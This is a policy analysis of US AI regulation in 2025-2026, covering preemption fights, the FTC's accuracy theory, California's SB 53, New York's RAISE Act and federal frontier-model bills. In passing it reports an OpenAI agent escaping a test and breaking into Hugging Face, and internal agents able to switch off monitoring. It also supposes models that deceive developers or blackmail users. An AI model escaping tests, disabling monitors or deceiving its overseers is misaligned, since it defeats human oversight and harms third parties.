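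They conclude that officials should enforce general law, and that legislatures should add to it only when cases reveal a gap.

The evidence is mixed on whether early mistakes in legislation last. The Video Privacy Protection Act suggests they do, since it is still in force although Congress wrote it around video rental stores, which have almost disappeared. But Colorado has already repealed and replaced its law on algorithmic discrimination, as Moriarty noted. Unpredictability supports both sides of the argument, because if nobody knows what the next model will be able to do, legislators will struggle to write good rules for it and its developer will struggle to show that it is safe.

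For frontier risk, the argument that existing law is enough depends mostly on learning from cases and enforcing the law in time. Courts can learn about defective cars because there are many crashes, each small compared with the whole country. An AI catastrophe might come without smaller cases before it, and the first one could be too large for any court to remedy.

Some business lawyers object instead that enforcement without specific rules is unfair to companies. Covington's *The Risk and Reward of Federal Approach to AI Regulation* (2025) pointed to the 42 state attorneys general who had sued social media platforms, often under laws that had nothing to do with social media. The platforms had to guess what the law required, and Covington expected enforcement against AI companies to be "a mess" for similar reasons. When the law sets only a general standard, a developer may not learn that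 its safety testing was inadequate until a court rules against it.

### Waiting for harm

The most serious objection is that enforcement comes too late when the harm can't be undone. A court can order a company to refund customers it overcharged, but it has no comparable remedy for a pandemic.

Some supporters accept that enforcement usually waits until harm has occurred, and think it should. Ferguson told a House committee in May 2025 that "we address problems as they arise", according to The Record's *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur*. He argued that by the time regulators understood a new technology, it would have changed. This is a reasonable answer for harms that society can survive and repair, but it doesn't address harms too severe for that.

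Others reply that the FTC need not wait for harm to occur, since it can seek early injunctions and act on likely injury. Even Ferguson acknowledged in his Rytr dissent that the FTC can prove deception without showing that anyone was deceived. California also seeks to prevent future harm through its public-nuisance claim against OpenAI.

Supporters also count on deterrence, since a developer that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. But no company could pay for the worst catastrophes, so Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes punitive damages for smaller disasters. When a model caused a small disaster that could easily have been a huge one, the court would also charge the developer for the risk it had taken. Weil concedes that this would help prevent only the large disasters that tend to come with smaller,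 more likely ones. If the danger is a model that behaves well until it does something catastrophic, the threat of a lawsuit probably won't be enough.

The investment firm a16z has also made an exception for the largest risks. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, the firm still puts punishing harmful uses first, but asks Congress to protect against "catastrophic cyber and national security risks" and to set a national standard for model transparency.

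## The view that one federal rule should replace the state laws

Supporters of a single national standard, including a16z, want Congress to preempt state laws on the same subjects so that AI developers follow one set of rules. In 2025 they tried twice to get a ban on state AI laws through Congress and failed both times. The Trump administration has since challenged those laws through the courts and federal agencies, but there is still no general federal law to replace them.

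### The case against fifty rulebooks

A company with customers in every state can't easily build a different model for each one, so it may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Purnell and Thierer (2026), of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, call this the "Sacramento effect" in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*. On this argument, California's legislature ends up making rules for people in Ohio, who can't vote it out. According to S&P Global, Representatives Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy similarly complained that New York's frontier-model law made the state a "de facto national regulator".

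Purnell and Thierer also expect fifty sets of rules to raise costs, delay new products, and lead nervous companies to do more than any law requires, while the United States is competing with China. Small firms would suffer most, since a start-up needs much the same legal advice as a large company but has fewer customers to pay for it. The Justice Department made this point in court about Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, saying it would "disproportionately burden small businesses and start-ups", as KUNC's *Justice Department joins Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reported.

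Supporters of a single federal rule usually cite the number of bills as evidence of the problem. Purnell and Thierer cite MultiState, a company that tracks legislation, which counted more than 1,800 AI-related measures pending in July 2026. MultiState also counted 145 AI-related laws that states enacted in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to S&P Global. But "AI-related" is a broad label. Purnell and Thierer acknowledge that some of the pending measures don't regulate anything, and their total includes federal bills. If 2026 resembles 2025, most of the pending measures won't become law.

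The number of laws also doesn't measure the cost of complying with them. Purnell and Thierer put no dollar figure on compliance, and neither did Trump when he made the same argument in an executive order. The Sacramento effect weakens the cost argument a little, because a company that follows the strictest state's rules everywhere is following something closer to one set of rules than fifty. The objection is then mostly about who writes those rules. Contradictory laws would be a worse problem, since a company could not comply with both, but Purnell and Thierer don't name two states whose AI laws contradict each other.

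The worry about small firms is more convincing for laws on hiring software or chatbots than for laws on frontier models, which few start-ups can afford to train. But frontier risk gives supporters of a federal rule one very good argument. If a model helps someone release a pathogen in Texas, people in every other state are in danger, and no state legislature is accountable to all of them. This is a reason for Congress to pass a strong law, though much less clearly a reason to remove the state laws first.

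### Two defeats in Congress

House Republicans made the first attempt when they put a ten-year moratorium into the 2025 budget bill. The California Attorney General's Office said the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing any law or regulation on AI and automated decision-making. In May, 40 attorneys general objected, according to Kelley Drye's *State AGs push back again against proposed state law AI ban*.

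In late June, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed on a weaker version. It would have lasted five years and spared state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of people's names and likenesses, but only if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Companies could have used that condition to challenge the laws in court. Blackburn soon abandoned the compromise, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

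Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. This time 36 attorneys general signed the letter of protest, and the attempt failed too.

### The December 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. In the order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and promised to act against the most onerous state laws until one existed. Trump gave the work to four parts of the government:

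- The Justice Department had 30 days to set up the AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list would lose access to some of the money in a $42.45 billion broadband program.
- The FCC had to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Its deadline would run from the publication of Commerce's list.
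- The FTC had 90 days to explain when its ban on deception preempts state laws that make companies alter a model's "truthful outputs".

Trump also told agencies to consider withholding other grants from states unless they agreed not to enforce such laws.

The attorney general created the task force on time, in a memo dated January 9, 2026 (Department of Justice, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*). Its lawyers can argue that a state law interferes with interstate commerce, conflicts with federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. *The Coming AI Preemption War*, by the law firm Manatt, describes these theories as powerful in the abstract but fragile or untested in practice. It lists California's frontier-model law as one likely target, on the theory that the state is compelling companies to speak.

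Commerce missed its March 11 deadline for releasing the list. It still had not released it when the Justice Department went to court in late April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). The delay mattered because the broadband condition and the FCC's deadline both depended on the list.

xAI had brought the case on April 9 to block Colorado's law before it took effect on June 30, and the judge let the Justice Department join, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law* (2026). The intervention was apparently the federal government's first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law, as Proskauer's *Federal government intervenes in case seeking to invalidate Colorado AI law* (2026) noted.

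The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by pushing companies to discriminate in favor of some groups. Jenner & Block noticed that the department's complaint did not mention the law's effects on other states. So the administration's first case left out the main argument for a national rule, which is that one state shouldn't regulate the whole country. Colorado then repealed the law and enacted a revised one on May 14, before the original took effect.

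The administration published a legislative framework in March 2026, but Congress had still passed no general preemption by early December.

### What the exceptions would do

Trump told the advisers drafting the administration's proposed legislation that it should not override otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centers, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. This exception covers only the legislation, and nothing in the order prevents the task force from suing over a companion-chatbot law, even one meant to protect children.

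A preemption statute with a child-safety exception would probably change which AI laws states pass more than how many they pass. Legislators could keep passing laws about companion chatbots and synthetic CSAM, while their laws on frontier models and discrimination might be preempted. They would also have a reason to write any new AI rule as a child-safety rule, even if their concern was something else. Single-harm statutes already have an advantage because their victims are sympathetic, and this kind of preemption would give them a legal advantage as well.

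The exception makes political sense because few members of Congress want to tell grieving parents that their state can no longer protect children from chatbots. But after a chatbot harms one child, a parent can sue and a state can investigate. Rules made in advance matter more for catastrophic risks, and those rules are the most exposed to preemption.

### The FTC's theory

The FTC published its proposed policy statement on secretly distorted answers on July 1, 2026, almost four months late. In it, the FTC says companies have promised, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer that technology and resources allow. Secretly steering a model toward another goal, such as correcting what the company sees as historical injustices, may break that promise.

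Suppose a bank buys a model to predict which borrowers will repay their loans. The developer worries that the state will hold it liable if the bank's decisions discriminate, so it adjusts the model to approve different groups at more similar rates and doesn't tell the bank. The bank thinks it has bought the most accurate predictions available. Under the FTC's theory, the developer may have deceived the bank, and obeying state law would be no defense. The Commission's main example is Colorado. It notes that the state's revised law still allows companies to be held liable for discrimination by their customers (PYMNTS, *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots*, 2026).

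Two limits narrow the theory. Hallucinations, the false statements that models produce by mistake, don't count as deception unless the company misleads people about how often they occur. A company can also avoid liability by telling customers what its model is designed to do. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) warns that this would take more than a line in the terms of service, because the disclosure has to be prominent enough to change what people expect.

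The last step is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. The FTC argues that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5.

### Whether a policy statement can preempt anything

An FTC policy statement can't displace state law by itself. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes such statements as normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency can give. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 other attorneys general told the FTC that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law displaces a state's. They cited a 1986 Supreme Court ruling against the FCC, which held that an agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress has given it. That ruling could also hinder the FCC if it ever writes the disclosure standard Trump wants.

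It is harder to say whether a court would find that Section 5 preempts these laws. Congress sometimes states that a statute preempts state law, as it did for cigarette advertising. The FTC concedes that its own act contains no such clause, so it relies on implied preemption, which applies when state and federal law conflict, most clearly when nobody can obey both. But a company can follow Colorado's law without deceiving anyone if it tells its customers that it is doing so. Moriarty argues that by offering this option, the FTC implicitly conceded that companies can obey both laws.

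This leaves "obstacle" preemption, which applies when a state law interferes with what Congress was trying to achieve. Arnold & Porter suggest that the FTC could argue that laws like Colorado's make hidden distortion more likely, because they push developers to change outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. But courts have narrowed this doctrine, and Ferguson called it "incoherent" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Moriarty also points to the proposal's cautious wording, in which the FTC wrote that federal law preempts state law "to the extent it conflicts" but did not identify a conflict. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the FTC would have to persuade them with its final version.

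The FTC's argument could still affect what companies do. A developer that Colorado sues could use it as a defense, and a developer that complies with Colorado's law without saying so would have to worry about the FTC. The law firm Arnold & Porter expects some companies to welcome the theory but thinks it could create a good deal of uncertainty until a court has tested it.

### Accuracy, safety and free speech

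The 21 attorneys general also disputed the FTC's premise. They argued that a model's answers are never neutral, because developers choose the training data and then train the model to prefer some answers to others. Many companies, for instance, train their models not to help people make weapons of mass destruction, which in the attorneys general's view does not make the models less accurate. They added that most consumers expect the products they buy to comply with the law.

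The FTC's theory probably doesn't threaten a model's refusal to design a pathogen. The refusal does put another goal ahead of the user's, but companies publish their rules against dangerous uses, and few customers would be surprised by them. Arnold & Porter still expects companies to complain that the FTC has not clearly defined "accuracy" or "best output", and that general-purpose models have to balance accuracy against safety and other goals. The theory is less of a threat to laws that require transparency or risk management, because a company can usually comply with them and be honest with its users.

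Some of the sharpest criticism of the FTC came from people who dislike state AI laws. Purnell and Thierer agreed with the FTC about Colorado but warned that enforcing the agency's theory would require the government to compare a company's stated ideology with its code and its model's answers, which they think the First Amendment forbids. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shared the concern about state laws restricting speech but urged the FTC to show restraint with its own powers.

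In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller pointed out that the FTC had not identified one deceived consumer. In 2004 the Commission had refused to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced", saying that the public, not a government agency, should judge news content. Fentonmiller thought the FTC's new theory could even apply to Truthly, a chatbot that openly advertises its Catholic outlook but also promises to tell users the truth.

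Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it would police misleading claims about a product, which the First Amendment does not protect, and not a company's editorial choices. That argument works well when a company has advertised its model as politically neutral and then secretly trained it not to be, but less well when the FTC has only inferred a promise from the sale of a chatbot.

Until July 31 the FTC took comments on the draft, titled *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It did not say at publication whether or when it would adopt a final version, and at the end of August the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal.

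### The states' reply

The attorneys general who opposed preemption in November 2025 came from both parties and from states as different as California and Mississippi. They argued mainly that AI already posed serious risks, especially to children, and that states needed to be free to apply existing laws and write new ones. Bonta said he welcomed efforts by Congress but wanted to keep protecting Californians "while those efforts are ongoing". He has also argued that state officials are often the first to receive consumers' complaints, according to the National Law Review, which also reported that a bipartisan group had written to the FCC to oppose preemption there.

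The states have a strong case against every attempt so far, because each would have blocked or weakened state laws before Congress had written a general law to replace them. The 21 attorneys general wrote in July 2026 that "Congress has yet to act" and that states had filled the void. This was slightly exaggerated, since Congress had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act the year before, but that law covers only intimate images. Purnell and Thierer themselves accept that Congress needs to create a national framework and that states should keep enforcing general laws against fraud and consumer harm.

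The reply is weaker against a federal law that protects people. If Congress required serious safety testing of frontier models, a state could no longer defend its own law by pointing to Congress's inaction. It would have to show that stricter or different rules were worth the extra cost to companies and to people in other states.

The bipartisan agreement among attorneys general also has limits. Republican attorneys general from Idaho, Tennessee, Utah and several other states signed the November 2025 letter, but none of them joined the July 2026 comment to the FTC. They may have found it easier to oppose a ban on laws that protect children from chatbots than to defend Colorado's law on discrimination.

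## The view that frontier models need a law of their own

People who want a law specifically for frontier models are more concerned with when the rules start to apply than with which government should write them, the question in the preemption dispute. Consumer law matters mostly once a company offers something to the public, and they think a frontier model can become dangerous well before that.

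### Harm before the first customer

A developer spends months training and testing a frontier model, and often uses it inside the company before selling access. During that time, spies could steal the model, an employee could sabotage the safety controls, or the model could escape from a test, as OpenAI's agent did before it broke into Hugging Face.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that some of a model's most worrying traits, such as a tendency to deceive people, would probably arise during training, and that customers would have little chance of noticing them later. Rules on how people use AI wouldn't help much either, because the user may be the victim. For example, a law against using AI to blackmail people does nothing about a model that blackmails its own user.

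Secrecy makes the problem worse. A regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, but nobody outside the company can do the same with an unreleased model. Even after release, outsiders can query the model but can't see how the company trained it. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, concludes that governments know mostly what companies have chosen to tell them. Both papers therefore treat finding out what happens inside the companies as an early job for a frontier law, perhaps the main one.

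This is a good argument that somebody needs authority over a model before its release, but it doesn't prove that only a new statute can provide that authority. California's nuisance suit against OpenAI will test whether older law can provide some of it.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply AI rules to companies, whereas most proposals apply them to models or uses. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

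Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates drugs mostly one product at a time, which works because a pill doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank's controls fail, so regulators supervise the bank. They think AI is more like banking, since a developer keeps changing its models and must keep defending them against new attacks.

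Some dangers also have little to do with any particular model. A company might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds a powerful model. It might quietly abolish the committee meant to stop risky releases. Or it might run dozens of small models that are more dangerous together than one large model. A rule that applied only to models above a certain size could miss all of these.

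Regulating the company also avoids the question of when a changed model becomes a new one. Developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software. If the law requires a safety report for each new model, companies and regulators will argue about which models count as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities they have found, and report major decisions in between.

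Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately left open in the paper how strict the rules should be, and said they might disagree with each other about it. The rules could be as light as a duty to disclose or as heavy as nuclear regulation, with constant inspections and operating licenses. Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper.

### A national registry

Hadfield notes that the United States registers cars, pesticides and medical devices but has no register of AI models. China registers algorithms and chatbots. In 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a US register for the most advanced models. Before deploying such a model in the country, a developer would have to tell the government how large the model was, what data went into it, what safety tests the developer had run, and what the developer knew about the model's capabilities and risks. The government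 would keep this information confidential. The developer wouldn't have to pass any test but could face penalties for leaving information out.

Businesses buying access to a model would also have to check that it was registered, just as employers have to check that a new worker may legally work in the country. The government could then make customers stop using a model by suspending its registration. For example, if one developer reported a dangerous capability that its rivals hadn't tested for, officials could suspend the registration of the rivals' models.

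This off-switch works through customers, so suspending the registration of a model that its developer uses only internally might change nothing. Hadfield leaves open whether purely internal use should require a registration check. It would have to for registration to address the danger that supporters of a frontier law emphasize most.

Hadfield also wants a public register of AI agents that links each one to someone a court can hold responsible. The Hugging Face break-in shows why this could be useful, since the company didn't know whose agent had carried out the attack when it first disclosed it. But an agent that has escaped from a test is unlikely to identify itself, so the register would help more with ordinary business disputes than with loss of control.

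### California's SB 53

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier laws. All three concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on requiring developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

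California enacted a law for frontier models on its second attempt. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026.

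SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law covers a developer once it starts training such a model, before any release. Most of the heavier duties fall only on large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including revenue from affiliated companies.

The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model doing one of these things:

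- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it tests for these risks, responds to them, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the dangers of using its models internally. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

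All frontier developers must publish basic information when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This resembles consumer law's ban on deception, except that nobody has to show that the statement would mislead a consumer.

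The duty to report critical safety incidents is narrower than it sounds. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable, because it injured nobody and began in a hacking test. OpenAI later admitted that agents it used internally had been able to switch off monitoring, which seems closer to what the legislature had in mind.

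SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

That list does not include outside safety evaluators, so a researcher who takes a concern to one gets less explicit protection from SB 53 than a researcher who takes it to the attorney general. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, one of whom believed the company had put its near-term interests ahead of safety. According to the Associated Press, another of the three, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the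 problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings weren't about safety concerns.

Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, and only against large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. The companies also write their own frameworks, so a company that promises little in its framework has few commitments it could violate.

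### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December in exchange for amendments that replaced much of it with language based on SB 53.

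As amended, the act uses the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers and also requires them to publish a framework. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York left out whistleblower protections like California's, but it created an office to oversee large developers within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. That office is close to the kind of regulator Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind.

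Neither law has much of an enforcement record. The RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, but California's best-known case against a frontier developer, its November suit against OpenAI, relies on the much older laws of public nuisance and deception. An attorney general who wants a court to change how a company tests its models has a reason to prefer those older laws, because the penalty under SB 53 is a capped fine for breaking rules that the company largely wrote itself.

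### Three proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labor groups all objected to the draft. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

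Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. The bill still proposed uniform national standards, with duties that depended on the developer's size. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on another draft in September. That draft would have created a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws.

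By early December the politics had changed. Hashim and colleagues compared Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

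| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No general licensing requirement | Developer needs government approval | Model must meet government safety standards |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Yes, through licensing | Yes |
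| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Republican sponsor | None formally | None | Maloy |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it best fits the argument about timing. Government evaluators would test a model before any deployment, including internal use. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which describes what happened to Hugging Face fairly well. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments".

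The act's biggest problem is its start date. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act passed, but most of the act would take effect 18 months after passage, a longer wait than the time since California enacted SB 53. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its rules would begin in the summer of 2028.

Congress is unlikely to pass any of them that soon. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump can veto what they pass, so support from Republicans like Maloy will still matter.

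### Would the largest companies capture the regulator?

Critics worry that a frontier law would protect the companies it is supposed to control, because a licensing system could keep new competitors out. Industry support for regulation doesn't reassure them. CSIS recalled that OpenAI once advocated licensing for powerful models, and according to Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), the largest companies were "clamoring for regulation" in September 2026.

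The usual reply is to exempt small companies. Both state laws exempt them from most duties, and the Carnegie proposal exempts them from all. This addresses the cost to start-ups, but not the risk that officials become too friendly with the companies they supervise or hope to work for them later.

Hadfield, working with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes a market in regulators. The government would set the outcome, for example that a model should not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It would license several private firms to turn that goal into detailed tests and rules, and each developer would have to hire one of them. A firm that went easy on its clients could lose its license and therefore all its business. Hadfield thinks these firms would be no more likely than a public agency to be captured by the companies they regulate,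 and perhaps less likely.

This depends on the government noticing that a firm has been too lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. With catastrophic risks, the government might not have clear evidence that an auditor was too lenient until a catastrophe happened. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts both rely on independent verifiers, so they would face this problem. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, at least don't need to win the developer's business.

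### Thresholds that age

Any law aimed at frontier models has to define which models count, and computing power is becoming a worse guide. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which performed better when it had more time to work on a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but as Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out, it almost certainly used too little training compute to meet the threshold in SB 1047. SB 53 sets its compute threshold at the same number of operations.

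Counting the operations is also difficult. If one model generates the training data for another, a regulator has to decide whether to include the computing power used to generate that data. If a covered model invents a training method that needs far fewer operations, its successor may be more capable and still fall below the threshold. Two states could answer these questions differently, so the same model could count as a frontier model in one state but not the other.

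A spending threshold should last longer, because the list of companies spending billions changes more slowly than the technology. Companies could try to split their spending between subsidiaries, but banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one. Spending is also a better test than revenue, because a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train an extremely capable model and still escape SB 53's framework requirement and its fines.

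A spending threshold won't help if dangerous capabilities become cheap to develop. A model two years behind the frontier might eventually be good enough to help someone make a pathogen, and hundreds of companies might be able to build such a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They think the leading companies would still need special rules, because new dangers would tend to appear there first. They also favor spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure.

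### Does the government know enough?

How well an approval requirement works depends on the people who decide. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made this point about a proposed release requirement that would rely on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The requirement won't have much force unless CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

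The small number of developers makes this easier. The institute counted about five frontier labs and suggested that, with so few, government testing could be faster and more independent than creating a private testing industry. Hadfield thinks hiring experts is only part of the solution, since most of the relevant knowledge is inside the companies. A registry would bring some of it into government, and placing evaluators inside the companies would bring in more.

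The lack of expertise is therefore a reason to start with disclosure, and a weak reason to do nothing. But disclosure doesn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. A government that wants the power to block one needs people who can tell which models are dangerous, and finding those people will take time.

### Slowing useful work

People who favor regulating how AI is used say that rules on developers would delay medicines, better software and other benefits. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules on uses can be more burdensome, because they apply to far more people than a law on a handful of developers would. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill on AI in important decisions such as hiring. They thought its wording could have forced a business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, since an algorithm would decide who saw the ad.

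The drawbacks of a law for frontier models depend on what it requires. SB 53 makes companies write documents but doesn't make them wait for permission, as the MONITOR Act would. Each delay would hold back good uses along with bad ones. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, for example, keeping it off the market protects people from attackers but also stops companies from using it to find and fix flaws in their own software. A regulator could reduce this harm by letting defenders use the model before everyone else.

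Some supporters now want to slow development deliberately. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of its research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their own successors. On December 7, 2026, California legislators went further and proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The delay is valuable if safety research can't keep up with models that improve themselves, but it may achieve much less if developers in other countries don't slow down too.

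## Can consumer-protection law set safety standards? The FTC's record

Congress has passed none of these bills, so the closest thing to a federal safety standard for most AI products is whatever the FTC can require under Section 5. Starting in 2002, the Commission used that law, which never mentions computers, to develop a fairly detailed set of data-security requirements, almost entirely by settling cases. It could try the same with AI, but courts have been restricting its powers since 2018, and it has already withdrawn one of its few cases about what an AI system does.

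### One product, two tests

Between 2023 and mid-2024 Cox Media Group, a broadcaster with a marketing arm, sold small businesses a service called Active Listening. Cox told customers that its AI listened to conversations through smart devices, worked out which people nearby were about to buy something, and aimed advertisements at those people, who had opted in. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data. Cox and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup.

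To prove deception, the FTC must first show a representation, an omission or a practice. Here it had marketing materials and sales pitches. The claim must also be likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. The FTC counts small businesses as consumers, and the owner of a garage cannot check what an advertising algorithm listens to. Finally, the claim must be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy. The Active Listening claim was clearly material, since a customer who only wanted an email list could have bought one for less. The FTC did not have to prove that Cox meant to cheat anyone or that anyone lost money. Judge Edith Jones identified these as the differences between deception under Section 5 and traditional fraud in *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026).

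The FTC said that if the product had worked, collecting people's voices without adequate consent would itself have violated Section 5. It did not say under which test, but unfairness fits. The hardest element to show would be substantial injury, because under the FTC's 1980 policy statement emotional harm alone does not ordinarily count. The Commission would probably argue that secretly recording families at home is serious enough anyway. The families could not reasonably have avoided the recording, since they had "agreed" to it only by accepting an app's mandatory terms of service. The benefit to weigh against the injury, slightly better-targeted advertising, would be small.

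In a deception case, the FTC compares a product with what the company said about it, so a company can avoid most of these cases by promising less. A safety standard that applies whatever the company promises has to come from unfairness cases, in which the FTC judges the product itself, however honest the company has been.

Cox and the other two firms settled without admitting the allegations, and the FTC made the orders final on August 26, 2026. Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the others $25,000 each, for a total of $930,000. The orders last 20 years (PPC Land, *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*, 2026). During that time the firms may not misrepresent what their marketing services do, how they use voice data, or whether people have consented. They must keep any test or study that casts doubt on their claims, and any record that tends to show they have broken the order. FTC staff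 may pose as customers to check that the firms are complying.

### How settlements became rules

Cox's order binds only Cox, but its competitors' lawyers will read it. The FTC built its data-security rules this way, through orders against individual companies. In 2002 it settled with the drug company Eli Lilly, which had promised privacy to people using an email reminder service for Prozac and then sent a message that showed all 669 subscribers' addresses. The FTC treated the broken promise as deception. In 2005 it brought a case against BJ's Wholesale Club, a retail chain whose poor security had let thieves copy customers' card details. This time the FTC called the poor security itself unfair, so it did not need a broken promise.

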